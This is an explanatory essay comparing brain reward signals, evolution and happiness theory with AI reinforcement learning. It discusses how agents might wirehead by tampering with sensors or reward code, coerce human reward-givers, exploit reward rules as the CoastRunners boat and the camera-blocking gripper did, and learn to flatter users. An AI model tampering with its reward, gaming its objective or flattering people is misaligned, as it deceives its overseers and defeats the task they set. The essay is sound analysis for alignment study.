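# Reward signals as proxies for fitness and happiness, and how they are hijacked in brains and AI systems

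## The argument and the terms it uses

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) describes rats that repeatedly pressed a lever when each press sent a current into their brains. AI researchers cite the case because many AI systems also learn from an internal reward, and a capable system might find a way to trigger that reward without doing the task it is meant to reward. They also cite it because the current rewarded the rats without helping them survive or reproduce, which is what natural selection shaped their brains to do.

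In biology, fitness is how well a gene or an organism passes genetic copies to later generations. Inclusive fitness also counts the copies that relatives carry. Animals do not work out how an action will affect their fitness. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses squirrels as an example. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters, so the urge spread. Squirrels hide nuts because they want to, without being able to connect nuts, winter and mating in spring.

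Animals learn much of their behaviour, and reward signals guide that learning. A reward signal is an internal quantity, in a brain or a learning program, that strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. *Biomimetic alignment*, an essay on what AI designers might take from animal brains, points out that the brain produces these signals itself from perceptual cues, rather than receiving them from the environment. The brain can give a cue the wrong value. If an animal's brain counted swimming towards a large creature with sharp teeth as a success, the animal would get better at doing it. The signal is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that cannot be measured directly.

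### The argument in five steps

The argument that runs from rats to AI has many versions. Most of them contain these steps:

1. Natural selection favours fitness. Variants that leave more copies spread, whatever the animals carrying them happen to want.
2. Organisms respond to reward signals, which tracked fitness in the conditions where their ancestors lived.
3. Other things can set the signals off without the benefit. An electrode does so, and so does a drug or a sweetener without calories.
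4. People seek such things out, some of them at great cost to themselves.
5. AI systems that learn from a proxy reward will therefore do something similar.

The third step, applied to drugs, is called the hijack account. It holds that drugs falsely signal a fitness benefit to a reward system that evolved without them. Researchers dispute this account, but a weaker version of the argument doesn't need it, because electrodes and sweeteners already show that a reward signal can occur without the benefit.

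Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, goes through all five steps in about a page. Eating and reproducing stimulate reward signals in mammals, injury stimulates aversion signals, and addictive drugs or implanted wires corrupt these signals. He then asks whether an artificial agent's utility function, the formula it uses to rank outcomes, could be corrupted in the same way. Hibbard concedes that mammal brains do not fit his mathematical framework for agents and calls the two only analogous. Steps 1 to 4 are claims about biology that biologists can check, but step 5 depends on this analogy, so readers need to know how brains and programs each learn before they can judge it.

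### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward function is the rule that assigns rewards to events, for example one point for each parcel delivered and minus ten for a collision. Designers either write this rule themselves or train a second program to assign rewards by imitating human judgements. The policy is the rule the program uses to choose its actions, which is learned in training rather than written by designers.

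"Reward" in this sense is a quantity that changes the learner, whether or not the learner seeks it. An AI system that chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded in training is a reward-seeker. Whether training produces reward-seekers is an open question about policies, and the answer can't be inferred from the name of the training method.

Rewards often come late. A chess program may get its only reward when the game ends, forty moves after the blunder that lost it. In 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, an interview with the author of a book on the subject, Christian explains one remedy, temporal difference learning: the learner need not wait for the reward, because it can learn from changes in its own estimate of how things are going. The size of the change is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received, plus what is now expected, and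 what had been expected. In symbols:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the total future reward the learner predicted in its old situation, r is the reward that has just arrived, V(s′) is its prediction in the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. Suppose a program predicted 4 points from its position, and then its opponent makes a mistake that raises the prediction to 7. No reward has arrived, so r is 0, and with γ set to 1 the prediction error is 0 + 7 − 4 = 3. The program raises its old estimate by a fraction of this error, to 4.3 if the fraction is a tenth. When the predicted 7 points arrive at the end, the error is 7 + 0 − 7 = 0 and the program learns nothing from them.

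Dopamine is a chemical messenger between nerve cells. Cells in the midbrain release it into regions involved in motivation and learning, and its level rises when an animal eats, mates or takes an addictive drug. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague interpreted recordings of dopamine cells that fired when monkeys unexpectedly received a drop of juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the cells fired at the cue instead, and fired less than normal if the juice didn't come. This pattern roughly matches a prediction error. Hibbard takes such matches to mean that animals learn by the same algorithms as computers, but a correlation can't establish that. If the match holds even approximately, though, an electrode or drug that raises dopamine has the same effect on learning as events turning out better than expected, and the brain strengthens whatever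 the animal was just doing.

A reward signal can be a poor guide to happiness as well as to fitness, because it can drive behavior without producing pleasure. Neuroscientists treat wanting, the pull towards a thing, and liking, the pleasure of having it, as separable brain processes. Olds and others soon announced that they had found the brain's "pleasure centers", but according to an essay in The Conversation on the history of the idea, later neuroscientists suspect the electrical stimulation may have produced craving without enjoyment.

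### Two conclusions about AI

"Something similar", in the fifth step, covers two different predictions, and writers often move between them without notice.

One prediction is that a capable agent will wirehead, which means setting off or altering its own reward signal instead of doing what normally earns it. AI researchers also call this reward tampering. Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in his 1969 science-fiction story "Death by Ecstasy". *What is wireheading*, a short introduction for people interested in AI safety, suggests picturing a counter in the agent's head that records how satisfied it is. A wireheaded agent has a high count even though its goals in the world remain unmet.

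Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter put the idea in symbols in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). An observer looks at the state of the world and issues an inner reward ř. A chess judge, for instance, gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent sees only r = d(ř), where the function d represents how the state of the world, including the agent's own sensor, affects the reward on its way to the agent. A working sensor leaves ř unchanged. If an agent that chooses its actions by r alone has rigged its sensor to report 1 every time, it has no further reason to play well, because d returns 1 whether it wins or loses.

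The same gap exists wherever the reward has a physical location. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the reward function as code running somewhere, with inputs and an output that the agent might access. In one hypothetical case, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update and installs a reward function that always gives the maximum reward. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), worry most about systems in which a human supplies the reward, because the agent would then have an incentive to coerce that person.

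*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that a trained system could come to want the reward number instead of the task because its evidence doesn't distinguish the two. If designers send a large reward whenever the world is as they like it, and leave the agent to infer what pleased them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what counted. No observation can refute this, because the two always occurred together during training. The argument assumes an agent that forms hypotheses about what its reward refers to and acts on them. The rat offers little support for it, because the rat didn't need a hypothesis about its own brain. It pressed the lever, the current strengthened pressing, and it pressed again. The rat found its reward signal by accident, while the AI prediction usually concerns a system that sees the opportunity in advance and plans for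 it.

The other prediction is goal misgeneralisation. A system misgeneralises its goal when, in new conditions, it competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Such an agent wants the wrong thing in the world, but it does not tamper with its reward signal. The standard example is the human taste for sweetness. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* describes how flavour correlated with nutrition, and nutrition with fitness, so a liking for sweet things helped genes spread until people could manufacture sweet things at will. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a critical response to Yudkowsky and Soares, paraphrases their general claim that one can predict little about what a mind will want in other settings from knowing how selection or training formed it. Nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex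 with contraception. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares added that slight deviations in a weak system can become very large once the system is more capable.

Contraception is the clearest example of this structure. A desire for sex was enough to produce children when sex reliably led to them, and it persists unchanged now that people can have one without the other. (Falling birth rates are a separate matter, with causes besides contraception.) Sucralose is a harder case because it triggers sweet taste without supplying calories, which seems similar to stimulating the brain with an electrode. But someone who puts sweetener in coffee wants the coffee to taste sweet and isn't thinking about their dopamine cells. Electrodes illustrate wireheading because the current bypasses food, taste and everything else that normally comes before the signal.

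### Reward hacking and wireheading

Much of the literature does not distinguish wireheading from reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend while the reward function works as written. The Conversation describes the best-known case as wireheading. In 2016, two researchers trained an AI system on a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, and rewarded it for the items it picked up along the track. The system found a spot where it could skid in circles and collect items indefinitely, and it never finished the race. This is reward hacking, because the fault lay in the reward rule and the system earned its reward under that rule without tampering with the count.

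*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes an example of wireheading. The agent moves around a grid and earns ordinary rewards, but if it steps on one particular tile, it can modify its own sensors so that every later observation carries the largest reward the program allows, about 10 to the power of 16. After that, its reward no longer depends on what happens in the grid. *AIXIjs* describes this as almost by definition the rational choice for a reward maximiser, which is true, but it follows from defining the agent's goal as maximising the reward signal itself.

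Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, classify wireheading as a special kind of reward hacking that interferes with measurement. They still want separate names because the remedies differ. A designer can fix the boat's behavior by writing a better rule. If an agent can overwrite the result, however, a better rule won't help, and the designer has to keep the agent away from the channel that carries its reward.

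The boundary between the two categories is not sharp. One of Africa and Ting's examples of reward hacking is a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. The gripper did not alter any code or sensor, but it did obstruct the view on which its reward depended, so it could fit either category under a definition based on measurement.

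Flattery in chatbots raises a similar problem for the word "misgeneralisation". *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares it to the squirrel's urge, because training often reinforced language models for flattering users and they seem to have acquired something like a drive to flatter. This is fair as a comparison of drives. But if human raters rewarded flattery during training, the models learned what the reward function reinforced, and the failure began as reward hacking. In a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right throughout training and the system still learns the wrong goal from it.

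### Which levels correspond

Animals and AI systems each have three levels at which things can come apart:

| Level | Animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Where the standard comes from | Selection for fitness | The designer's intention |
| What teaches the learner | The reward system | The reward function |
| What the learner ends up with | Learned wants | The policy |

People who disagree about the argument disagree largely about how to match the two columns. If each entry is matched with the one beside it, a brain learning from its reward system resembles a program learning from its reward function. An electrode in the brain then clearly corresponds to a rigged sensor, and the rat is relevant evidence.

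Yudkowsky and Soares read the table diagonally. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares humans developing AI to natural selection rather than to engineers designing a machine from first principles. Selection for fitness then corresponds to training on a reward function, and the tastes that selection built into people correspond to whatever an AI system comes to want. This comparison is natural for someone interested in blind processes that keep what works, but it pairs inborn tastes with learned wants. The liking for sugar comes from genes and belongs in the middle row of the animal column. In a reading straight across the table, its counterpart is the reward function itself, and a person who learns to buy ice cream has learned just the behavior that their reward system reinforced.

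In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes the claim that AI systems' abilities will leap suddenly, as humans' did. He argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution, which he compares with the learning a single animal does in its lifetime. A summary of another of his essays, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, covers his dispute with Yudkowsky about goals. Yudkowsky cites contraception as proof that selection failed to make people want inclusive fitness. Pope replies that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so evolution could not attach a reward to that concept, whereas AI systems encounter human values directly in training.

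Pope's reply removes one obstacle, but a model could still understand what its developers intend without being moved by it, as *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* acknowledges, though it is on the optimistic side. That essay compares AI training to dog breeding rather than natural selection, because breeders, like AI developers, choose both the surroundings and the traits they reward. It considers learning in the brain a better analogy for how fine the adjustments are, though people cannot choose what their own brains reward. It also acknowledges that a superintelligent dog might replace its owners with better ones, and that no analogy is a substitute for studying trained systems. *Re-biologizing RL* (2025) argues that evolutionary dynamics can plausibly operate inside a living brain within one lifetime. If so, the top two rows of the table's animal column are less distinct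 than they appear.

Which prediction the human evidence supports depends on the reading chosen. If training resembles natural selection, people show that a process selecting for one thing can produce minds that want other things. AI training selects for reward, so we should expect a trained system not to want reward. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* draws this parallel between people who do not maximise their fitness and language models that do not maximise their reward. On this reading, contraception is evidence for goal misgeneralisation and against wireheading. If training instead resembles learning in a brain, the electrode is evidence for wireheading, at least for agents that come into contact with their reward signal, and contraception tells us much less about AI. Both predictions could still be true, of different systems or of one system at different stages.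 But a writer who argues from contraception to strange goals and from the rat to a craving for reward has used two incompatible readings of the table, and must defend each one separately.

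## Evolutionary theory: why selection builds reward signals

Animals want food, sex, warmth and company, rather than as many descendants as possible. Several economists have worked out why selection would favour this. In their models, an animal that knows little about the world often does best with rewards that differ from fitness. A gap between the two therefore doesn't show by itself that anything has gone wrong, which affects how much one can infer from drugs and electrodes.

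### Why animals don't simply want descendants

Fitness is a bad signal to learn from. Offspring arrive long after the choices that led to them, and what happens to many of them depends on luck. They are also few, which is the problem that the economist Arthur Robson stresses in his survey of the field, *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001).

Suppose an animal spends five breeding seasons in one valley and five in another. In the better valley it has a 50 per cent chance each season of raising a surviving offspring, and in the worse one a 40 per cent chance. After ten seasons, the worse valley will have produced more young about one time in four, and the two will tie almost as often. By then the animal may have no breeding seasons left. But it will have eaten thousands of meals, so it can choose much sooner if it judges the valleys by how well it eats, provided that eating well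 tends to mean leaving more young.

In Robson's formal version of this, an animal repeatedly chooses between two gambles whose odds it doesn't know. Each outcome is a rate of eating, and each rate of eating produces offspring at some average rate. An animal born with the right values for food can follow a simple rule of thumb and, over many choices, maximize its average number of offspring. One that waits to count its offspring will sometimes settle permanently on the worse gamble. The inborn values do better because they condense the experience of many ancestors into a form one animal can use. Real animals handle such problems well. In one experiment, great tits gave up some food early on to find out which of two sources yielded more, and came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum.

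Robson compares evolved reward signals to the scores used by Deep Blue, the chess computer. Deep Blue couldn't search to the end of a game, so it looked some moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by the pieces left and their placement. Analysing many complete games can provide the right weights for such a score. The program then picks moves by the score, although only winning matters.

Inheriting values also requires less information than inheriting an instruction for every choice. An animal that might meet any two of 100 foods would need 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 instructions, one for each pair, but it could make the same choices by comparing 100 inherited values.

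Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, prove that an animal with a full understanding of causes and probabilities would do best by caring about descendants alone. It could work out for itself that food leads to survival and survival to descendants. But that understanding is hard to get into a brain. Mutations can easily make some animals like carrots a little more and others a little less, and selection then keeps whichever liking works best. To build in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on health, selection would have to search a vastly larger space. An animal can't learn such links quickly enough from its own life either. Nobody is born knowing, for example, that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time, a figure Samuelson and Swinkels mention.

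In their model an animal either accepts an option, such as eating something, or declines it. Accepting leads to success, for example surviving long enough to reproduce, with probability p. Declining leads to success with probability q. The true advantage of accepting is Δ = p − q, but the animal has only rough impressions of p and q, which give it an estimate δ. Success has a value of 1 to the animal, and the act of accepting carries an additional reward y that selection can adjust. The animal accepts when

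y + δ > 0

and the value of y that maximises its fitness satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The second line means that when the animal is undecided, accepting and declining are equally good on average. If its impressions are accurate at those moments, the best y is zero. Otherwise the reward has to correct the error.

One of their numerical cases illustrates the correction. The animal knows its chance of success if it eats, which varies evenly between 0 and 1 from one occasion to the next. Its chance if it doesn't eat is always 1/3, but its estimate of that chance is random, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When the two chances look equal to the animal, its chance with food averages 1/2, so eating is better by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. An animal that cared only about success would therefore turn down too many meals. If the animal estimates the advantage of eating as t, the true advantage averages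 1/6 + t/2. An animal that also values eating by an amount y is indifferent when t = −y. The true advantage at that point averages zero if y = 1/3, so the best taste for eating is worth a third as much as success.

The reward attached to an action reflects how badly the animal misjudges that action when deciding, so a very valuable action can carry no reward of its own. If an animal likes sex and understands which behaviour leads to it, courtship needs no separate pleasure. Rewards and discomforts should be strongest where the animal's own judgement is least informative. People, for instance, are unlikely ever to have good evidence that they should stop blinking, and discomfort forces them to blink after a few seconds.

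The same reasoning explains some inner conflict. A hunter can judge fairly well whether today's hunt is dangerous, because he can observe game and weather. His judgement that food is plentiful and he can skip a meal is less reliable, since a famine may come next year after generations of plenty. His fitness is therefore higher if food within reach tempts him more than food he would have to hunt. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection could produce this difference by making it unpleasant to leave available food uneaten. People who are content to leave cashews in the pantry find them hard to resist on the coffee table. In this model, such temptations would have been useful even in the ancestral environment, whereas many writers attribute them to a mismatch between old appetites and modern plenty.

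These results apply to a simplified animal. They assume that selection has had time to find the best reward and that the animal uses a single rule to interpret all its impressions. They show that selection could favour tastes for food and sex over a wish for descendants, but explaining how any particular taste arose requires other evidence.

Tooby and Cosmides (1992) wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers" (quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*). The wiki illustrates this with taste. People who eat too many calories and too few vitamins don't start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, as they would if taste buds tracked fitness.

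One can object that the formula mixes two levels of description. A chess program executes instructions, and that is how it pursues good positions, so an organism might pursue fitness by executing adaptations. The two descriptions agree for as long as the surroundings resemble those in which the adaptations evolved. The cheeseburger matters because there they disagree, and behaviour follows the adaptation. (Whether fitness was ever a target of selection at all is a separate dispute.)

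### The best reward for a limited learner

Textbook reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and leaves open where it came from. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed an answer modelled on evolution. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, extended it and tested it with simulated animals. They keep fitness and reward apart. A fitness function F assigns a score to a whole lifetime, while the learner only ever receives rewards. The best reward function is the one whose learner ends up with the highest average fitness:

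r* = arg max (over r in R) of 𝔼[F(h)], with h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩ and E ∼ P

Here R is the set of candidate reward functions, and A(r) is the learner when it learns from reward function r. E is an environment drawn at random from a distribution P, and h is the history of the learner's life in that environment. The formula nests one search inside another. Within each lifetime, the learner looks for behaviour that brings reward, as an animal does when it learns. Across lifetimes, an outer search compares reward functions by the fitness their learners achieve, as natural selection does, or as an engineer does by trying out one reward function after another.

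The candidates always include a reward function that rewards fitness as it accrues, so by definition the best candidate can't do worse than that one by this measure. The simulations were needed to find out whether the best one does better, and why.

In one of them, a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and one of the dead ends holds a worm. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches the worm's square. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at one of the other two dead ends. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in a lifetime of 10,000 steps.

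The bird builds a model of its world by counting what has followed each action in each situation, and at every step it plans the best course according to that model. The model is flawed because each situation is defined only by what the bird can currently observe, which leaves out which corridors it has just checked.

Singh and colleagues searched over rewards with two parts, one for having just eaten and one for novelty. The novelty part equals 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The table gives each part's weight and the average number of worms over 200 simulated worlds.

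| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating typically caught about one worm in its life. After that, its model predicted food where it had found food before, and it got stuck. A bird that wandered at random did more than fifty times better. The most successful bird received nearly all of its reward for trying things it hadn't tried lately, so it patrolled the corridors systematically. Its model was just as wrong about where the worms were, but the reward for novelty outweighed the error. It still needed some reward for eating, because otherwise it would have eaten worms only when it hadn't tried eating lately.

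A second simulation produced something like play. The learner lived on a larger grid with two boxes, and could get food only by opening a closed box and eating at the next step, before the food escaped. In one condition, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of the 54,000 reward functions tried gave a hungry learner a smaller penalty when it opened a box (−0.01) than when it didn't (−0.05). This learner spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, and was ready when the food came. Some other reward functions favored opening boxes so strongly that the learner kept both open even more of the time, but it lost fitness because it didn't stop to eat.

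Singh and colleagues explain these results by the learners' limits. The box learner's life was too short to learn the best behaviour from food alone, and the bird couldn't represent its own situation properly. They note that with unlimited time, a stable world and an adequate memory, a learner rewarded directly for fitness would reach the behaviour that maximises fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels started from a different kind of limit and also concluded, by algebra, that a separate reward makes up for something the learner can't do. This agreement supports the general point better than the nine-square bird example could alone.

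David Ackley and Michael Littman ran a related simulation in 1991 in which reward signals evolved. Their artificial creatures inherited a fixed network that rated how good a situation was, and learned during life to act in ways that raised the rating. Populations with both evolution and learning survived better than populations with only one. Creatures that starved or were killed by predators before reproducing left no copies of their rating network, so the simulation needed no separate fitness function.

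Singh and colleagues did not test what happens when the world changes after the search is over. In both sets of experiments, they scored each reward function on the same distribution of worlds they used to select it. If worms began to reappear in only one corridor, the bird with the strong taste for novelty would presumably keep patrolling all three. The simulations explain why rewarding a well-chosen proxy can work better than rewarding the goal itself, but not how badly the proxy can fail later.

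### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Brains also can't produce rewards of unlimited size or detect arbitrarily small differences between them. Robson compares the problem to choosing the range on a voltmeter. The needle barely moves if the range is too high and jumps to the top if it is too low.

In his simplest example an animal compares two options drawn from the same distribution, but it can only feel whether each lies above or below some threshold. If both fall on the same side it has to guess. Writing F for the share of options that lie below the threshold, its chance of a wrong choice is

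½F² + ½(1 − F)²

A threshold that 90 per cent of options fall below gives an error rate of 41 per cent. The best threshold is the median, which gives an error rate of 25 per cent. An animal with nine thresholds, spaced so that equal shares of the options fall between them, has an error rate of only 5 per cent. When the animal moves to richer or poorer surroundings, the thresholds should shift.

Some brain cells respond to a reward's relative value. Robson cites recordings by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz from monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. Many cells responded more strongly to the signal for whichever of two rewards the monkey preferred. These cells responded more strongly to the signal for a middling reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better.

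Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, built a theory of happiness on this idea. Their earlier draft (Rayo and Becker, 2005) describes a forager who picks a plan for gathering fruit, brings home an amount y that depends partly on luck, and then feels happiness V(y). She chooses the plan with the highest expected happiness. But her happiness has a floor and a ceiling, here 0 and 1, and she can't tell two plans apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount.

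Both limits matter. If she could feel every difference, any happiness that rose with the harvest would lead her to the best plan. If happiness had no ceiling, making it rise ever more steeply would solve the problem of small differences. With both limits in place, the slope has to go where it does the most good, which is around the harvest that a good plan normally brings. As the smallest difference she can feel shrinks towards zero, the best happiness function approaches a single step:

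V(y) = 1 if y ≥ ŷ, and 0 otherwise

where ŷ is the expected harvest from the best plan.

Suppose a forager's best plan brings 10 fruits on average and a slightly lazier one brings 9, with each plan's results varying by chance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. If happiness rose evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 fruits, the two plans would differ by 0.01 in expected happiness. If happiness instead jumped from 0 to 1 at 9.5 fruits, halfway between the averages, they would differ by about 0.13. A forager who can't feel differences smaller than 0.05 would therefore notice the difference between the plans only with the jump.

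The expected harvest changes with season, skill and luck, and the step has to follow it. If good conditions tend to persist, last period's harvest is the best predictor of this one, and the forager is happy only when she beats it. If everyone faces the same weather, the neighbours' harvest tells her what was possible, and she is happy when she beats them. When both apply, Rayo and Becker derive the reference point

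ŷ(t) = y(t−1) + [ȳ(t) − ȳ(t−1)]

where ȳ is the neighbours' average. A neighbour who suddenly becomes rich makes her unhappy for one period, and after that his wealth cancels out of the formula.

In this model she always chooses well, so only luck puts her results above or below expectation. Her expected happiness is the same in every period, however much she has gathered before. This resembles the prediction error in reinforcement learning, where an expected reward also produces no signal, although Rayo and Becker derive their result from the theory of incentive pay. They compare the step to a bonus that a firm pays for beating a target. The step becomes a smoother S-curve if very high or low happiness itself strains the body, or if the forager has information about which targets are realistic that her genes cannot encode.

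A forager who foresaw all this might hold back today so that tomorrow's target would be lower. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, suggest that selection may have reduced this problem by separating the value people expect from a choice from the value they later experience. Psychologists report that people routinely overestimate how much a choice will do for them. On this view the overestimate keeps them striving. (This is a different separation from the one between wanting and liking.)

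The theory predicts that people get used to almost everything, and *Hedonic Capital* cites a growing body of formal evidence that wellbeing tends to drift back after both good and bad events. The best-known study is much weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. In 1978 Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 22 other people and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average and the comparison group at 3.8, too small a difference to mean much in groups of that size. The accident victims averaged about 3.0, which doesn't suggest a full recovery. The study questioned each person only once, so it couldn't show any fading, although Robson repeats the common summary that the joy of a lottery win fades quickly to just above the normal level.

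Larger studies have found that people adapt, but not completely. In 2004 Richard Lucas and colleagues reported on a yearly survey that had followed some 24,000 Germans for up to 15 years. People who lost their jobs became less satisfied with life and then partly recovered, but on average they didn't return to their old level even after finding new work. In 2020 Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published a survey of Swedish lottery players, taken 5 to 22 years after the draw. Large prizes had made winners more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the effect was wearing off. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller.

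This last difference matters for the theory because Rayo and Becker model a feeling that guides the next choice, while people who judge their lives as a whole may consider facts, such as a paid-off house, to which that feeling has already adjusted. The Swedish results are compatible with a moving reference point for feelings but count against one for life satisfaction. The German results are harder to reconcile with the theory, unless being out of work also damages a person's later prospects in ways that keep falling short of expectations. For surveys of income and happiness, Rayo and Becker allow a looser reference point that need not adjust fully to a permanent change.

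If the theory is even roughly right, a low level of happiness is not evidence that a person is doing badly in terms of fitness or that their reward system is broken. The signal was useful for comparing options, and its average level carried little information.

### Dopamine as a metric that can fail

The models so far describe proxies that work. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) ask why proxies of every kind tend to stop working. They open with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats, and later for rats' tails. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but tailless rats began to appear in the streets, and some people bred rats for the bounty.

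John and colleagues describe such cases with four terms. A regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for that goal. In Hanoi, the officials were the regulator, fewer rats was the goal, rat tails were the proxy, and the residents were the agents. Neither the regulator nor the agents have to be people or have intentions. In their account of the brain, the organism is the regulator, utility or fitness is the goal, and a reward signal such as dopamine is the proxy. The agents are preferences and habits, which compete for the brain's resources. A habit that raises dopamine grows stronger whether or not it benefits the organism, just as tail-cutting grew in Hanoi.

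Their central claim is that selecting by an imperfect proxy always creates pressure for the proxy and the goal to diverge. They diverge only when nothing in the system holds that pressure in check, and often only partly. This condition keeps the claim consistent with the simulated bird, whose reward differed greatly from fitness but still served it well, because nothing on the bird's nine squares offered novelty at the expense of worms for long. It also makes the claim hard to refute, because whenever a proxy keeps working, one can say that something is holding the pressure in check. Predicting failure in a particular brain would require knowing which easy sources of the signal are available and what limits their use. A refined drug is one such source, and satiety is one of the limits that usually apply to food.

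The account also leaves the brain's goal vague. Utility, fitness and wellbeing can conflict, so a signal that fails one of them may be serving another. Birth control, for example, can increase people's welfare while reducing the number of their children. The psychiatrist George Ainslie makes this vagueness his first objection in a published reply, *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024). Natural selection works over generations. It may already be correcting some people's response to alcohol, since certain populations carry a gene that makes drinking less attractive, but too late for anyone now alive. Ainslie argues that within a lifetime, goals can only be based on patterns of reward, and their connection with fitness is purely historical.

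Addictions work through the same reward process as every other choice, so that process alone can't identify them as failures. Ainslie proposes to identify them by how long the preference lasts. A proxy is a hijacker if it leads to a preference that is only temporary, and a goal is an objective that outlasts such preferences. If someone steadily preferred a drug before, during and after using it, only an eventual loss of fitness would distinguish that preference from an ordinary goal.

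He names two mechanisms that could produce temporary preferences. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more gently. A common formula divides the value by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k is a constant. Suppose k is 1 per day, an evening's drinking is worth 6, and a clear head the next day is worth 10. Ten days ahead, the drinking is worth 6/11 = 0.55 and the clear head 10/12 = 0.83, so the person plans to stay sober. On the evening itself, the drinking is worth 6 and the clear head 10/2 = 5, so the person drinks and later regrets it. If value fell by the same proportion every day, the order would never reverse.

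The other mechanism is a burst of appetite that people fail to foresee. Someone who calmly plans an evening doesn't feel the craving that the first glass or a strong emotion will arouse, and so doesn't account for it. Ainslie thinks both mechanisms need more study, but that addiction is a distinct category only if some such mechanism exists.

His reply extends beyond drugs. He thinks much reward arises in the imagination, and that a belief can survive because it is rewarding to hold. The belief that Matisse painted the picture on one's wall can keep its value without predicting anything, as long as it stands out from the other stories one could just as easily tell, much as a currency keeps its value by being scarce. Such proxies can become goals in their own right without a regulator having set them up.

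Ainslie's test fits the experience of people who resolve to stop using a drug and then relapse. Oddly, it also implies that a contented lifelong smoker has not been hijacked, while a person who keeps putting off exercise to watch television has. The test conflicts with the evolutionary models at one point. A person who would rather the cashews stayed in the pantry, but eats them when they are on the table and regrets it afterwards, has a temporary preference in Ainslie's sense. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, however, selection would favour that preference because it corrects the person's overconfidence about future meals. Steady, untroubled use of contraception is the reverse case, since it reduces fitness without any conflict of preferences.

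"Hijacked" can mean that a reward signal no longer serves fitness, or that it overrides what a person prefers most of the time. A drug might cause only one of these. Researchers can look for evidence of the first by counting users' deaths and children, and of the second by studying relapse and regret.

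## Animal experiments with electrodes and drugs

A rat can't report that it regrets pressing a lever, so experimenters can only record what it works for and what it gives up in exchange. Both depend on what else is in the cage. In the experiments that made brain stimulation famous, the rats had a single lever and no alternative. When later experimenters added food, foot shocks, sweetened water or another rat, the results changed.

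### The first rats with a lever

James Olds came to McGill University in Montreal in 1953 as a psychologist with little training in brain surgery. He wanted to study a midbrain network involved in sleep and waking. As Thompson recounts in *James Olds* (1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, one electrode in a rat's brain missed its target and landed in a pathway from a group of structures then associated with smell. Olds gave the rat a mild current whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and it kept going back. The next day he drew it to a different corner within five minutes by stimulating it each time it stepped toward that corner.

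He then withheld the rat's food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received current halfway along the right arm. It learned to run to that point and stop there, never reaching the food. This is an early case of an animal choosing stimulation over food, although the test involved one rat and one day without food.

Olds used a lever to measure how strongly stimulation attracted a rat. The first rat given a lever learned to press it in a few minutes, and then stimulated itself about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. One shock delivered without a press was enough to start it pressing again.

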